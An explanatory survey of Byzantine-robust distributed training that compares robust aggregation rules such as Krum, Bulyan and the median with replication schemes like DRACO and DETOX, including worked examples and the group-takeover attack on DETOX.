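# Attacks by all-knowing adversaries on replicated distributed training, and the defences against them

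## How replicated training works and what an all-knowing attacker can do

Replicated distributed training trains a machine-learning model on many computers at once and gives each piece of work to several of them, so that a central machine can compare their answers. It defends against Byzantine faults, in which a machine may return anything at all, either because it has broken down or because an attacker controls it. One such machine can ruin ordinary distributed training. Comparing answers exposes a wrong one when other machines return the correct one, but an attacker who knows which machines share which work can try to control most of the machines assigned to the same piece. Replication schemes differ mainly in how they assign work to machines and in what the central machine does when answers disagree.

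### One step of training

A model consists of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures the model's error on the data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

*ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) describes the common arrangement for training a model on a cluster. One machine, the parameter server, holds the data and the model, and the other K machines are workers. At each step the server draws a random batch of samples, splits it into f parts, called files, and sends them to the workers with the current parameters w. For each of its files, a worker adds up the gradients over the samples and returns the sum. The server combines the returned vectors into one gradient g and replaces w by w −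 ηg, where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Training is synchronous, so the server waits for every worker before it updates w.

In the simplest setup, the baseline, there are as many files as workers, and each worker handles a different one. No other worker computes the same gradient, so the server has nothing to check it against.

### Why averaging fails, and how far robust aggregation helps

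The usual way to combine the gradients is to average them. Suppose a model has a single parameter and three workers. The two honest workers send 1.0 and 1.2, and an attacker who controls the third wants the average to be −5, so it sends −17.2. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that when gradients are combined by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, one Byzantine worker that knows the other vectors can choose its own to make the sum equal any target. Even without that knowledge, it can outweigh the honest vectors by sending a large enough one.

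Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose result a minority of false vectors cannot move arbitrarily far. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the K reported values for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. If most workers are honest, the median stays within the range of honest values, but that range may include harmful values. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

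The geometric median treats the gradient as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the reported vectors. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) relies on a lemma that bounds its error. If all but a fraction α of the vectors lie within a distance R of the true gradient, and α is below one half, then the geometric median lies within R · 2(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) of the true gradient. The factor multiplying R is about 2.7 when α is one fifth and 6 when α is two fifths, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half.

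Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one of the reported vectors. It scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its K − q − 2 nearest neighbours, where q is the largest number of Byzantine workers, and outputs the vector with the lowest score. If the score included the distances to all the other vectors, two cooperating attackers could defeat it. One would send a vector so remote that it dragged the centre of the whole set away from the honest gradients, and the other would send a vector at the new centre, which would then be selected. Krum's proof requires that 2q + 2 < K and that honest gradients scatter little compared with the length of the true gradient. With 15 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, the formula puts the permitted scatter at about 13% of that length. Larger batches reduce the scatter, but the gradient also shrinks as the model improves.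 *Fall of Empires* points out that the assumption becomes less likely to hold the better training converges.

Krum has a second weakness, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault exposed in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). Small differences between honest gradients in many coordinates add up to a large distance, and an attacker can concentrate that whole distance in one coordinate. *Cronus* (2019) describes the forged vector as equal to the average of the honest ones in every coordinate but one. If a model has a million parameters and honest gradients deviate independently from their mean by about 0.01 in each coordinate, two honest gradients lie about 14 apart. A forged vector that differs from the mean by 10 in one coordinate, a thousand times the ordinary deviation, also lies about 14 from each honest gradient, so its distance from them gives no reason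 to reject it.

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a remedy called Bulyan, which works in two stages. It first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a set of plausible gradients. Then, for each coordinate, it averages only the values nearest to the median of that set. The set contains K − 2q gradients according to *FedGraM* (2025), and K − 2q − 2 according to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021). Bulyan tolerates fewer Byzantine workers than Krum because it needs K ≥ 4q + 3. With 15 workers, Krum's condition on the number of workers allows 6 to be Byzantine, and Bulyan's allows 3.

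No rule of this kind can reliably separate a forged gradient from an honest one that came from unusual data. In the baseline every worker has its own file, so honest gradients differ anyway, and an attacker can hide a forgery inside the natural spread (a later section covers the ways of doing so). Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that some of the harm is unavoidable. They considered strongly convex problems, in which the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, and gave each of K workers n samples of its own. If a fraction α of the workers is Byzantine, no algorithm can bring the error in the learned parameters below the order of

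α/√n + 1/√(nK).

Adding workers shrinks only the term 1/√(nK). If a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, the two terms are equal at about 25 workers, ignoring constant factors, and adding more workers beyond that improves accuracy only a little. The expression also omits the number of parameters, d. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean grows with √d if the gradients are assumed only to have bounded covariance.

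### Copies of one gradient, and a vote

Redundancy removes the natural variation among honest workers' results. If the server gives the same file to r workers, the honest ones return the same vector, provided their machines round numbers the same way. If two of the returned vectors differ, then at least one of the two workers is at fault.

Replication takes more computing time, because the cluster processes every sample r times. Blanchard and colleagues rejected it because there would be no point in distributing the computation if every worker repeated all of it. The schemes in this field use only a few copies, often 3 or 5. Each worker then handles l = fr/K files, which is called its load.

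Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy illustrate the procedure with 6 workers, 4 files and 3 copies of each file, which gives every worker a load of 2. Four files form exactly six pairs, so one assignment that fits these numbers gives each worker a different pair:

| Worker | Files it computes |
|---|---|
| W1 | A, B |
| W2 | A, C |
| W3 | A, D |
| W4 | B, C |
| W5 | B, D |
| W6 | C, D |

The server receives twelve vectors, three for each file, and for each file accepts the vector that occurs most often. Suppose an attacker controls W1 and W2. Only W1, W2 and W3 compute file A, so if W1 and W2 return the same false vector for it, they win the vote two to one and the server accepts that vector. But W1 is outvoted by W4 and W5 on file B, and W2 is outvoted by W4 and W6 on file C, so the attacker decides only one of the four gradients.

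If the attacker instead controls W1, which computes A and B, and W6, which computes C and D, it loses every vote two to one. The server's update is the same as if both workers had been honest.

Of the 15 possible pairs of workers, 12 share a file and 3 share none, so in a cluster this small a random pair could usually distort a file. The importance of choosing the right workers is clearer with three, although that is half the cluster and more than the schemes usually allow for. W1, W2 and W3 all compute A and distort only that file, while W1, W2 and W4 overlap pairwise on A, B and C and distort all three.

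For odd r, an attacker needs r' = (r + 1)/2 of the r workers on a file to be sure of distorting its gradient, such as two of three or three of five. Odd values of r prevent a tie between two answers. An attacker with fewer than r' workers in the whole cluster cannot distort any file's gradient.

After the vote, the server has f gradients, one per file. The server can average them, but if some files may be distorted, it makes sense to use robust aggregation instead. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy take the coordinate-wise median. Voting reduces the number of false gradients, and the median limits the effect of those that remain.

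### Four powers of the attacker

The omniscient adversary in this literature has four distinct powers, and a defence may depend on the adversary lacking just one of them.

The attacker knows which files are assigned to which machines. In the example, it knows that W1 and W2 share file A and that W1 and W6 share nothing. If the server follows a published scheme with a fixed numbering of the machines, anyone who learns the numbering can work out the assignment. The attacker also knows the model and the defence. Chen and colleagues assume it knows all the data and even the random bits that the server draws, so averaging a random selection of gradients doesn't help the server.

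The attacker chooses which q workers to control. This choice gives it no advantage in the baseline, where any q workers spoil exactly q gradients. With redundancy, workers share files, which makes some sets of workers more useful to the attacker than others.

The attacker can change which workers it controls at every step. This adds nothing if the assignment of files to workers is fixed and the server keeps no record of past votes, because the best set of workers to control is then the same at every step. Changing workers helps when the server reshuffles the files or excludes workers that have given wrong answers before. The attacker can then choose workers to suit each new assignment and abandon those that have come under suspicion.

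The attacker makes its false answers match. If W1 and W2 returned different false vectors for file A, the server would hold three different answers and no majority.

*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) separates some of these powers by considering three attackers. The strongest has all four. In the weakest attack, Byzantine workers act independently and falsify every file they process. The intermediate attacker controls a random set of workers, fixed for a number of steps, and falsifies only the files on which they hold a majority. It needs knowledge and coordination to do this, but it doesn't choose which machines it controls.

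Real causes of failure rarely combine all four. An intruder who has broken into the cluster's management system could read the assignment, choose machines and coordinate them. One who exploits a flaw in particular machines gets only the machines that have it. Changing the set at every step is less plausible in either case, because it requires a foothold on many more than q machines, and an intruder with that foothold has little reason to use only q at a time.

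Another customer of the same cloud provider might take over workers that run on hardware it shares. It could coordinate these workers and compare the files they receive to find out which ones they have in common. But the provider decides which workers share that hardware, so the attacker can choose only among the workers it can reach. This attacker resembles the intermediate attacker of Konstantinidis and colleagues.

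A hardware fault has none of the four powers. Several machines that share a defect may return the same wrong vector and win a vote by accident, which is the closest hardware faults come to coordination.

The omniscient adversary is therefore a worst case more than a likely opponent. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy defend it as a fair and consistent way to compare schemes, and add that weaker, random attacks may also deserve study. A guarantee against the worst case also covers weaker attacks, but a scheme built for it may use more computation than those attacks would justify.

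### What the schemes take for granted

The server is trustworthy and holds the whole data set. If it failed or cheated, no vote among the workers would help, but Blanchard and colleagues note that standard methods can replicate the server to avoid a single point of failure. Fewer than half the workers are Byzantine (q < K/2). Many rules also require the server to know q or an upper limit on it, which Chen and colleagues suggest estimating from records of past failures.

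Replicated training requires the server to hold the data, so it does not carry over to federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model on data that never leaves them. The server cannot send one device's data to others, so it cannot get independent copies of a gradient. Much of the work on robust aggregation is aimed at federated learning, where aggregation rules must work without copies. In a data centre, the machines do not need to keep data private from one another, so the server can send any file to any worker.

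### Measuring the damage

A file is distorted if the server accepts a false gradient for it. The distortion fraction is the number of distorted files divided by f, and its worst case is the largest value that any choice of q workers can produce. In the example with 6 workers, two Byzantine workers distort at most one file of four, a fraction of 0.25. In the baseline, any q workers distort q/K of the gradients, which here is 2/6, or about 0.33. A scheme whose worst-case fraction is above q/K uses more computation than the baseline and lets the attacker distort a larger share of the gradients.

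The fraction determines which robust rules the server can still apply after the vote. If c files may be distorted, Bulyan needs at least 4c + 3 gradients, and Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that draws on several workers' gradients, needs 2c + 3. The fraction also predicts severe failures fairly well. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, using 25 workers, 9 of which were Byzantine and sent the true gradient with its sign reversed. An older voting scheme, DETOX, had a distortion fraction of 0.6 and stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Their own scheme, ByzShield, had a fraction of 0.36 and reached a relatively high accuracy.

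In the same setting, however, Multi-Krum without redundancy did better than ByzShield, although its distortion fraction was also 0.36 (9/25). The two methods faced the same number of false gradients but used different rules to combine gradients. The fraction also ignores what the false gradients contain, so a reversed gradient and a carefully forged one count the same, whatever they do to the model.

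A scheme can reduce the fraction of gradients an attacker distorts and still lose accuracy. Konstantinidis and colleagues report that their scheme Aspis performed less well under reversed gradients than its much smaller distortion fraction would suggest. They attribute this to its large batches. With 15 workers and 3 copies of each file, Aspis splits each batch into 455 files, so the batch must contain at least 455 samples, and large batches can slow training and hurt performance on new data. In a separate linear regression test where Byzantine workers sent a constant vector, the geometric median without redundancy converged faster than Aspis, even though the attacker distorted a larger share of the gradients the median received.

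## DRACO: enough copies to recover every gradient exactly

If every file has at least 2q + 1 copies, q Byzantine workers cannot win the vote on any file, whichever workers the attacker picks. *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact to recover the exact sum of the true gradients at every step, so the finished model is identical to one trained without attackers. Any proof that ordinary training converges therefore still applies. Unlike Krum and the geometric median, which need honest gradients to lie close together, DRACO requires no assumption about their spread or the shape of the loss.

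### Why 2q + 1 copies suffice and fewer do not

Suppose r ≥ 2q + 1 workers each return a gradient for the same file. At most q of them are Byzantine, so at least r − q ≥ q + 1 are honest and return identical gradients. A false vector can appear at most q times, even if all the Byzantine workers send the same one, so the true gradient wins the majority vote. This holds for every file, every choice of q Byzantine workers and every step, so the worst-case distortion fraction is zero.

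Now suppose that a file has only 2q copies, and split the workers that compute it into two halves of q. There are two situations that the server cannot tell apart:

- The true gradient is g. The second half is Byzantine and sends what honest workers would send if the gradient were g′.
- The true gradient is g′. The first half is Byzantine and sends what honest workers would send if the gradient were g.

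Workers outside the two halves do not have the file, so they send the same messages in both situations. The server receives identical messages but would have to produce a different sum in each situation. If it guesses at random, it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. A cleverer encoding of the answers would not help, because the argument doesn't depend on the format of the messages. Chen, Wang and colleagues state the bound for the average number of copies per file. If the average is below 2q + 1, at least one file has 2q copies or fewer, and the attacker can target that file.

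The argument assumes that the server has only the workers' answers. *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (2023) showed that q + 1 copies are enough if the server computes some gradients itself. A later section covers this approach.

### Fixed groups with a majority vote

DRACO comes in two versions. The simpler one uses a fractional repetition code, an assignment that earlier researchers designed to cope with slow workers. The server divides the K workers into K/r fixed groups of r = 2q + 1, and the batch into K files. All workers in a group compute gradients on the same r files and return their sum. For each group, the server accepts the vector that most members returned, then adds the K/r accepted vectors. Because a group's files always stay together, they amount to one larger file, and each worker has a load of 1.

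A short version of *DRACO* illustrates this with six data points and two groups of three workers. Each worker in the first group computes g₁ + g₂ + g₃, and each worker in the second computes g₄ + g₅ + g₆, where gᵢ is the gradient for data point i. If one worker in each group sent a false answer, the other two would outvote it and both sums would still be correct. But the guarantee covers only one Byzantine worker in total, because two in the same group could outvote the third.

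DRACO finds the majority answer with a method by Boyer and Moore that needs only one pass over the answers, whereas the work of comparing every pair would grow with the square of the number of workers. The server keeps one candidate answer and a counter that starts at zero. Whenever the counter is zero, the server takes the next answer as the candidate and sets the counter to one. Otherwise, it raises the counter by one if the next answer matches the candidate and lowers it by one if the answer differs. If one answer has a majority, it is the candidate at the end.

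The K workers can be split into groups of 2q + 1 only if 2q + 1 divides K. For example, one attacker requires groups of three, but four workers cannot be split evenly into threes.

### The example with four data points

Chen, Wang and colleagues use that case to introduce a different idea. Each of four workers computes the gradients for three of four data points and sends a single weighted sum of them. One of the workers, W2, is Byzantine and sends an arbitrary vector e.

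| Worker | Data points | Message |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1, 2, 3 | g₁ + 2g₂ + 3g₃ |
| W2 | 1, 2, 4 | e |
| W3 | 1, 3, 4 | g₁ − g₃ + 2g₄ |
| W4 | 2, 3, 4 | −g₂ − 2g₃ + g₄ |

No two messages are meant to be equal, so the server can't vote on them directly. But it can compute the full sum g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ from any two honest messages. Half of W1's message plus half of W3's gives the sum, and so does W1's plus W4's, or W3's minus W4's.

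In an example with one parameter, the four gradients are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. W1 sends 14, W3 sends 6 and W4 sends −4, and each of the three pairs among them yields 10. The combination 2g₁ + g₂ + 3g₄ fits the other workers' weights, so an honest W2 would send 16. If it sends 40 instead, its pairs with W1, W3 and W4 yield 18, 34 and 22. Among the six pairs, 10 occurs three times and every other value occurs once. A different false number would not help W2, because any two of its three pairs agree only if it sends 16.

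This method becomes impractical in a large cluster. In general, the server needs K − 2q honest messages to compute the sum. With 45 workers and q = 5, it would have to compare the results from all of the roughly 3.2 billion possible sets of 35 messages.

### The cyclic code and its decoder

The second version of DRACO, the cyclic code, finds the false messages without trying every set. The server arranges K files in a circle and gives each worker 2q + 1 consecutive files, starting one place after the previous worker's first file. Every file then has 2q + 1 copies, and K can be any large enough number. As in the example, each worker sends one vector, a weighted sum of its gradients with fixed weights.

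The weights come from Fourier analysis, which writes any sequence of K numbers as a mixture of K waves of different frequencies. The server gets such a sequence by reading the same entry of each message, from worker 1 to worker K. Chen, Wang and colleagues chose the weights so that honest messages contain only K − 2q of the K frequencies. The strength of the last of these K − 2q frequencies equals the sum of that entry over all the gradients. Anything the server finds at the other 2q frequencies comes from false messages.

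Weights with these properties always exist. For each file, K − 2q − 1 workers do not have it, so their weights for it must be zero. The file's weights are a mixture of K − 2q frequencies, each with a strength that can be chosen. Setting the last strength to 1 makes the total equal the sum of the gradients, and the other K − 2q − 1 strengths are just enough to produce the zeros.

The decoder works in five steps:

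1. The server draws a random vector with as many entries as the model has parameters and takes its inner product with each message. This turns K long vectors into K numbers.
2. It computes the strengths of the 2q forbidden frequencies in those numbers. If all are zero, it has found no false message.
3. If at most q messages are false, the strengths that they add follow a rule in which each strength is a fixed combination of the q before it. The 2q known values give q equations for the q unknown coefficients of this rule.
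4. The server uses the rule to work out what the false messages contribute at the other frequencies, and converts the result back into one number per worker. The number is zero for honest workers and non-zero for the others.
5. It discards the messages of the workers it has caught and computes the sum from the rest. At least K − q messages remain, more than the K − 2q that it needs.

With one attacker, the third and fourth steps reduce to a single division. The strengths at the two forbidden frequencies are complex numbers, which have a direction as well as a size. Dividing one by the other gives the angle between them, which identifies the attacker. With four workers the angle is 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and with 45 workers each has a different multiple of 8 degrees.

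The first step introduces a small gap in the guarantee. A false message escapes detection if its error is at right angles to the random vector, since the inner product is then zero. The probability of this is zero if the attacker has to send its messages before the server draws the vector, so the theorem for the cyclic code holds "with probability 1". An attacker that could predict the vector could construct such an error. Chen, Su and Xu assume an attacker that knows even the server's random bits, so the cyclic code has no guarantee against it. Fixed groups keep their guarantee because their vote uses no randomness.

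The weights are complex numbers, so messages could use twice the bandwidth. To avoid this, a worker can store half the gradient's entries as real parts and the other half as imaginary parts. For models with many more parameters than there are workers, the server's work in both versions grows in proportion to K times the number of parameters, whereas for Krum it grows with the square of K.

Both versions must also allow for rounding errors. In the cyclic code, these errors leave small values where the theory has zeros, so the server must treat values below a threshold as zero. When honest answers in a vote differ in the last digits, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy suggest grouping nearly equal answers. An attacker could then shift the result within the tolerance, so recovery is exact only up to that tolerance.

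### The experiments of 2018

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested both versions on Amazon's cloud with 45 workers, of which 1, 3 or 5 were Byzantine. They trained four networks: a fully connected network and LeNet on handwritten digits (MNIST), ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a small text network on film reviews. The largest, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters. Byzantine workers sent either the true gradient multiplied by −100 or a vector with −100 in every entry.

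DRACO converged in every run. Ordinary averaging could fail with a single attacker, and the geometric median sometimes failed when attackers sent the constant vector. The table below shows how many times faster DRACO was than the geometric median at reaching a given test accuracy when training ResNet-18 under reversed gradients. The first number is for fixed groups and the second is for the cyclic code.

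| Byzantine workers | 80% accuracy | 85% | 88% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 45 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 3.3 / 2.6 | 4.2 / 3.3 | median never got there |
| 3 of 45 | 2.8 / 2.2 | 3.4 / 2.7 | 4.3 / 3.4 | median never got there |
| 5 of 45 | 4.1 / 3.3 | 4.2 / 3.2 | 5.5 / 4.4 | median never got there |

On the film reviews the advantage was larger, at 5.4 to 19 times for fixed groups and 4.2 to 13 times for the cyclic code. The results for these two models don't support the abstract's claim of gains of up to "orders of magnitude".

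DRACO was faster because the server's computation of the geometric median of 45 long vectors took more time than DRACO's extra gradient computations. Those gradient computations were quick because the batches were small. In the timing tests on larger networks such as VGG-19, each batch had 180 images, about four per worker before replication. Larger batches would increase the time DRACO spends on replicated gradients but not the time needed to compute the median, so DRACO's advantage would shrink. The experiments did not compare DRACO with the coordinate-wise median, which takes much less work to compute.

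The attacks were crude, but this matters little for DRACO, because the content of a false gradient does not affect the result as long as the number of adversaries stays within DRACO's limit.

### Random or chosen attackers

Later papers disagree about what kind of attacker DRACO can withstand. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy) states that DRACO addresses only attackers who control a random set of workers, although it also reports DRACO's exact recovery with 2q + 1 copies. *Aspis* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021) also attributes "random failures" to DRACO. The longer 2022 paper on Aspis, by Konstantinidis and colleagues, instead lists DRACO's choice of Byzantine workers as "optimal".

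The 2022 description is right. DRACO's definition of tolerance requires the server to recover the exact sum for any set of at most q false messages, whatever they contain. The paper assumes that attackers cooperate, have unlimited computing power, and know the data, the algorithm and the defence. The theorems hold however the attackers came to control their workers. The server draws the random vector in the cyclic code independently of which workers the attackers control.

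The confusion probably comes from the experiments, in which the Byzantine workers were chosen at random at every step. With enough copies, choosing them deliberately would have given the same result.

### The price of exact recovery

The number of copies, and with it the computing time, grows with the number of attackers. In a cluster of 15 workers with the batch split into 15 files, the costs are as follows:

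| Byzantine workers (q) | Copies (2q + 1) | Share of the batch each worker computes | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7% | no groups needed |
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 5 groups of 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 33% | 3 groups of 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 47% | not possible |
| 7 | 15 | 100% | 1 group of 15 |

With q = 2, the 15 workers compute gradients only as fast as 3 workers would without redundancy. With q = 7, the largest value allowed by q < K/2, every worker computes the whole batch, so the cluster is no faster than a single machine and the other 14 workers only add protection.

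Each worker's share of the batch is (2q + 1)/K, so adding machines helps if the number of attackers stays the same. It helps much less if a fixed proportion of the machines is Byzantine. If a fifth are Byzantine, each worker must compute more than 40% of the batch, so even a very large cluster cannot compute gradients 2.5 times as fast as one machine. Chen, Wang and colleagues accept that median-based rules may tolerate far more attackers, but argue that in realistic settings only a constant number of machines is malicious.

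A year later, *DETOX* (Rajput, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which shares three of DRACO's four authors, took a different view of the extra computation, calling it prohibitive when there are many Byzantine machines. The DRACO paper had already suggested reducing it by recovering the sum only approximately, since slightly inexact updates often do little harm to training. DETOX keeps the fixed groups but makes them smaller, so an attacker who can choose which workers to control can outvote the honest workers in some groups.

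## DETOX: small groups and the attack that outvotes them

DETOX needs fewer copies than DRACO because it tolerates attackers winning a few votes. If Byzantine workers are rare and assigned to groups at random, two of them seldom land in the same group of three, so most votes still produce the true gradient. The server then applies a robust rule to limit the effect of the false gradients. This defence fails against an attacker who can choose which workers to control in each group, and who can thereby leave the server with a larger share of false gradients than it would have received without redundancy.

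### From votes to an update

DETOX assigns work in fixed groups, as the simpler version of DRACO does. The server draws the K/r groups at random before training starts, and at each step every worker returns the mean gradient over its group's file. In the design by Rajput and colleagues, the server combines the answers in three stages:

1. It takes a majority vote in each group. If no vector has more than half the votes, it uses a vector of zeros for that group.
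2. It sorts the K/r winning vectors at random into k sets and averages each set.
3. It applies a robust rule, such as the coordinate-wise median, to the k averages and updates the model with the result.

Averaging in the second stage removes much of the noise in honest gradients and leaves the robust rule with fewer vectors to process. Having fewer vectors helps most with Multi-Krum and Bulyan, whose computation grows with the square of the number of vectors. However, one false vector corrupts the average of its set, so the median in the third stage is safe only if more than half of the sets contain no false vector.

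With 45 workers and three copies, for example, the server has 15 winning vectors. If it divides them into five sets of three, two false vectors corrupt at most two of the five averages, and the median stays within the range of the honest averages. If it divides them into three sets of five, two false vectors can corrupt two of the three averages and determine the median.

In their experiments, Rajput and colleagues swapped the last two stages for Multi-Krum and Bulyan, applying the robust rule within each set and then averaging, because this gave better results.

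### The guarantee for random groups

The guarantee holds whatever the Byzantine workers send, even if they coordinate and know the loss function and the current model. But the attacker must choose its workers before the server draws the groups. It can choose them for any reason, since a random division treats every set of q workers alike. Drawing the groups at random once, before training, gives the same average damage as drawing the Byzantine workers at random at each step. The method therefore doesn't rely on the repeated draws, although Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy write that it does.

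Random groups also work well against many ordinary faults, such as power outages and communication failures. These faults do not target particular groups, and even one that affects a whole rack of neighbouring machines usually hits workers from many groups. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked whether such faults should count as worst-case attacks.

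Let ε = q/K be the Byzantine share of the workers. For five or more copies and ε below 1/40, Rajput and colleagues prove that the expected number of distorted files is at most

(2q/r) · (40ε(1 − ε))^((r−1)/2).

Every two extra copies multiply this bound by 40ε(1 − ε), apart from the change in 2q/r. The bound therefore shrinks exponentially as r grows if 40ε(1 − ε) is below 1, which requires ε to be below roughly 1/40. The number 40 comes from generous estimates in the proof, and the paper says its constants are not optimised.

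For three copies, the case in DETOX's main experiments, a separate lemma bounds the expected number of distorted files by q(4ε − 2ε²)/3 without requiring ε to be below 1/40. Konstantinidis and colleagues' statement that DETOX's theoretical results hold only below 1/40 is therefore true of the exponential decrease but not of the three-copy case.

By a corollary, the expected number of distorted files is at most 1 if ε is at most 1/80 and the number of copies, r, is at least 3 + 2 log₂ q. The next table compares this minimum r with the 2q + 1 copies that DRACO needs to recover every gradient exactly.

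| Byzantine workers (q) | Copies in DRACO | Copies in DETOX | Smallest cluster for DETOX's corollary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 80 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 240 |
| 8 | 17 | 9 | 640 |
| 32 | 65 | 13 | 2,560 |
| 128 | 257 | 17 | 10,240 |

With up to three attackers, the corollary does not reduce the number of copies needed, because DRACO gives exact recovery with the same number. The reduction becomes large only in clusters of many hundreds of workers.

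A further theorem bounds the error in the gradient that the server finally uses. It assumes that the gradients of individual samples come independently from one distribution, with a typical deviation σ from the true gradient. If the robust rule is the geometric median and the server forms k = 128 ln(1/δ) sets, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error is at most a constant times

σ · √(ln(1/δ)/b),

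where b is the number of samples in the batch. Ordinary averaging with no attackers has an error of about σ/√b, so no method could do much better. The bound does not grow with the number of workers or attackers, although the number of copies must rise slowly with q. But 128 is a large constant. A success probability of 98% requires about 590 sets, and therefore at least 1,770 workers even with only three copies.

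### Experiments with 45 workers

Rajput and colleagues tested DETOX on Amazon's cloud with 45 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, in 15 random groups of three. This setup does not meet the conditions of the corollary or the error theorem. One worker in nine was Byzantine, the corollary would have required nine copies instead of three, and there were only 15 winning vectors to sort into sets. The results are therefore separate evidence for the method and do not confirm either bound.

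The strongest attack in the tests was ALIE ("a little is enough"), in which Byzantine workers send vectors that deviate only slightly from the average gradient (the next section explains it). The table gives the test accuracy of two image classifiers, ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and VGG13 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

| Robust rule | ResNet-18, rule alone | ResNet-18, with DETOX | VGG13, rule alone | VGG13, with DETOX |
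|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |

DETOX improved every rule by at least 25 percentage points. The paper's summary says DETOX raised Bulyan on VGG13 from 11% to 60%, but the results give 46.8% for Bulyan and a figure near 60% for the median. DETOX also helped signSGD, a method in which workers send only the sign of each gradient entry and the server takes the majority sign. When Byzantine workers sent −1 in every entry, DETOX raised accuracy from 34.9% to 78.8% on ResNet-18 and from 2.1% to 40.4% on VGG13.

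Much of this improvement depends on which groups the attackers are in. If the server places five Byzantine workers at random among 15 groups of three, there is a 60% chance that no two of them share a group. In that case the vote removes every false gradient, while a robust rule without redundancy would still have to handle five false gradients among 45. On average, the attackers win 0.43 of the 15 votes. They can win at most two, and Rajput and colleagues allowed for two when they checked whether Bulyan had enough vectors.

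Reversed gradients did little harm to any of the rules, so the tests with that attack compared speed. Adding DETOX to Multi-Krum or Bulyan made training reach the chosen accuracy levels 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast. Adding it to the median made training about 5 times as fast on ResNet-18 and 10 to 12 times as fast on VGG13. The workers had more to compute, but the server spent much less time combining their gradients. Communication also became faster, which Rajput and colleagues attribute to workers finishing at more varied times and so causing less network congestion.

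Each DETOX worker computed gradients for 96 samples per step, against 32 without redundancy, and both methods covered a batch of 1,440 samples. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that redundancy cuts the effective batch size to a third. That is true if each worker does the same amount of computation with or without redundancy, because 45 workers with 96 different samples each would cover 4,320 samples and reduce the random error in the averaged gradient by a factor of √3. The experiments held the batch size constant, so redundancy tripled the gradient computation instead of making the gradient noisier.

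### Taking over one group at a time

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy published a simple attack on DETOX together with ByzShield. An attacker who knows the groups takes control of r' = (r + 1)/2 workers in one group, then r' in the next, and continues until it has fewer than r' left to place. In each of these groups its workers return the same false vector and win the vote. No choice of q workers can do better, because every group requires r' attackers of its own and no worker belongs to two groups. Each group's file is a fraction r/K of the batch, so the worst-case distortion fraction is

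⌊q/r'⌋ · r/K,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

The server assigns workers to groups at random, which hides the groups only at first. The groups stay the same throughout training, and all members of a group receive the same samples, so an intruder who can see what the server sends to different workers can work out the groups after a single step.

With K = 15 workers and r = 3, there are five groups of three, and two attackers in the same group can outvote its third worker. If workers are assigned at random, the number of Byzantine workers in a group follows a hypergeometric distribution. Fifteen workers can form 455 different groups of three. If four workers are Byzantine, 6 × 11 = 66 of these groups contain exactly two of them and 4 contain three, so a random group has a false majority with probability 70/455, or 0.154. This is also the expected distortion fraction, because the probability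 is the same for every group. With two Byzantine workers the probability is 13/455, and with six it is 155/455.

| Byzantine workers (q) | Chosen by group | Placed at random (average) | Baseline, no redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.154 | 0.267 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.341 | 0.40 |

With two attackers placed at random, grouping cuts the distorted fraction to about a fifth of the baseline. With six, it cuts the fraction only from 0.40 to 0.34. An attacker who chooses its workers distorts 1.5 times the baseline fraction in all three rows, even though the cluster does three times as much computation.

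If the attacker chooses which workers to control, fixed groups have a smaller distortion fraction than the baseline only when q is below r'. In that range the attacker cannot win any vote, and DRACO would also recover every gradient. At q = r', the attacker wins the vote of a group of r workers by controlling only r' of them, so the baseline has the smaller fraction. The two fractions are equal at q = r, but one more worker lets the attacker win a second group's vote, and the baseline has the smaller fraction for every q above r.

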